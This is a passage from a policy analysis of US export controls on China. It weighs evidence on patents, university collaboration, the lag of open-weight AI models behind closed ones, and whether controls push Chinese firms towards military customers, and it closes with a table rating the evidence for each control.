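The rule reduced imports, and other foreign suppliers only partly replaced them. It also seems to have encouraged Chinese research. The 361 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the chance that a supplier applied for any related patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. The comparison may also be biased, because officials dropped products partly for having less military value, and Beijing may have subsidised technologies with more military value in the same years. If so, some of the effect attributed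 to the American rule was caused by Chinese subsidies.

None of these studies traced a product or a patent to a military user, so they can show whether a control hurt a firm but not whether it hurt the PLA.

The evidence on universities is thinner. In *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific collaboration*, Lu and Xiao studied the Seven Sons' work with American institutions over about 20 years. In a preliminary analysis of more than 300,000 records, they found that this work declined significantly after the listings and that the Seven Sons shifted towards partners in China and other countries. If the new partners are as good as the American ones, the listings may have affected the Seven Sons' choice of partners more than their capabilities.

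International papers were also becoming a smaller share of China's output for other reasons. Papers with only domestic authors grew from 77 per cent of the total in 2018 to 82 per cent in 2025, according to *The Securitization of Science* (2026). The number of international papers still rose, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000. A study that measured only the share of international papers at a listed university would therefore probably find a decline even if the listing had no effect.

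Controls have also hurt American firms. Cao and colleagues found that American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents after their fields came under sanctions. Liu and colleagues cite research by Crosignani and others (2024) showing that American suppliers cut off from Chinese customers lost share value, bank lending, profits and jobs.

### The gap between open and closed models

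If controls are holding Chinese developers back, their models should lag behind the American leaders. The usual measure is how long an open-weight model takes to match a score that a closed model has reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the figure has grown by a day every day since. Comparisons over time should therefore use the gap at release.

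The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based that estimate on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, although Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for the previous GLM model, down from six to ten for earlier ones. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so listing didn't stop it from building the leading open-weight model for cyber operations, though it may have slowed the company down.

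How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

A narrow gap between American and Chinese models does not by itself show that controls failed, because without them the gap might have been narrower, or Chinese models might have led. Chinese developers can also keep up by distilling American models. Much of China's apparent progress rests on this, according to the November report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, which recommends penalties for it. If that is right, the gap reflects weak American defences against distillation as well as the effect of chip controls.

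Measuring the gap in months adds another problem. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, equal to eight points on its capabilities index, which implies that the leaders were gaining about two points a month. If they had gained only one point a month, the same eight points would have been a lag of eight months. Faster American progress can therefore make Chinese developers look closer without any improvement on their side.

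Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a company can run at once. A company may have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to run it for millions of users. That shortage would limit an army that wanted thousands of AI agents working at once, but would hardly affect a headquarters that wanted one system for summarising reports.

The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between China and the United States. According to Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the leading closed models, and laboratories in both countries may have better models that they haven't released.

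The gap between Chinese and American models would be more useful as a before-and-after measure. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). If the gap at release does widen in 2027, it will be hard to tell which control caused it, because Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month (Parekh, 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*).

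### Do controls push firms towards the military?

Critics of controls argue that a Chinese company cut off from American suppliers will buy from Chinese ones and look for customers in the Chinese state, including the PLA. A control could then strengthen the defence industry it was meant to weaken. Sun makes a version of this argument about small AI integrators.

The claim about suppliers has good support. Patenting by Chinese suppliers rose after the 2007 rule, and Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in fields that provide technology to sanctioned fields. The share of chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories bought from domestic suppliers reportedly rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025. Huawei, which the US government has tried to cut off since 2019, is now central to China's AI effort.

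Supporters of controls reply that Beijing wanted to replace foreign goods with Chinese ones anyway. It announced its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, years before the chip controls, and officials have pressed factories to buy Chinese equipment. Domestic substitutes can also be much worse than what they replace, as Huawei's output suggests. This argument is strong for EUV machines, which China has failed to replace in seven years, but weaker for the more ordinary goods in the 2007 rule. Controls probably sped up a shift already under way, but nobody has measured by how much.

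The idea that listed companies turn to military customers is mostly conjecture. Companies often get listed because they already supply the PLA, so military contracts after a listing are weak evidence that the listing led to them. The contracts that nontraditional vendors usually win are also too small to replace a large company's lost exports, though they could keep a small integrator going. An evaluator could test the idea by counting PLA awards to newly listed firms before and after their listing, and to similar unlisted firms over the same periods.

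### Signs of success

The last column shows the strength of the evidence about each control's effect on military capability. This evidence is usually weaker than the evidence about the control's effect on trade or research.

| Control | Sign of success | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on EUV machines | China still can't make the most advanced chips at scale | Fairly good, since no other supplier exists |
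| Limits on AI chip sales | Chinese developers have less computing power in total, including abroad | Good on quantity, weak on military effect |
| Rule on remote access | Chinese companies train less on foreign chips and don't make up the loss at home | None yet |
| Listing a company | It falls behind similar unlisted companies, and others don't fill the gap | Mixed, with studies pointing both ways |
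| Listing a university | Less militarily useful work changes hands, not just fewer joint papers | Weak |
| Defences against distillation | The gap widens most in the skills that copiers target | Weak, because other controls changed at the same time |
| A developer's usage policy | Independent audits find few banned uses | Almost none for classified networks |
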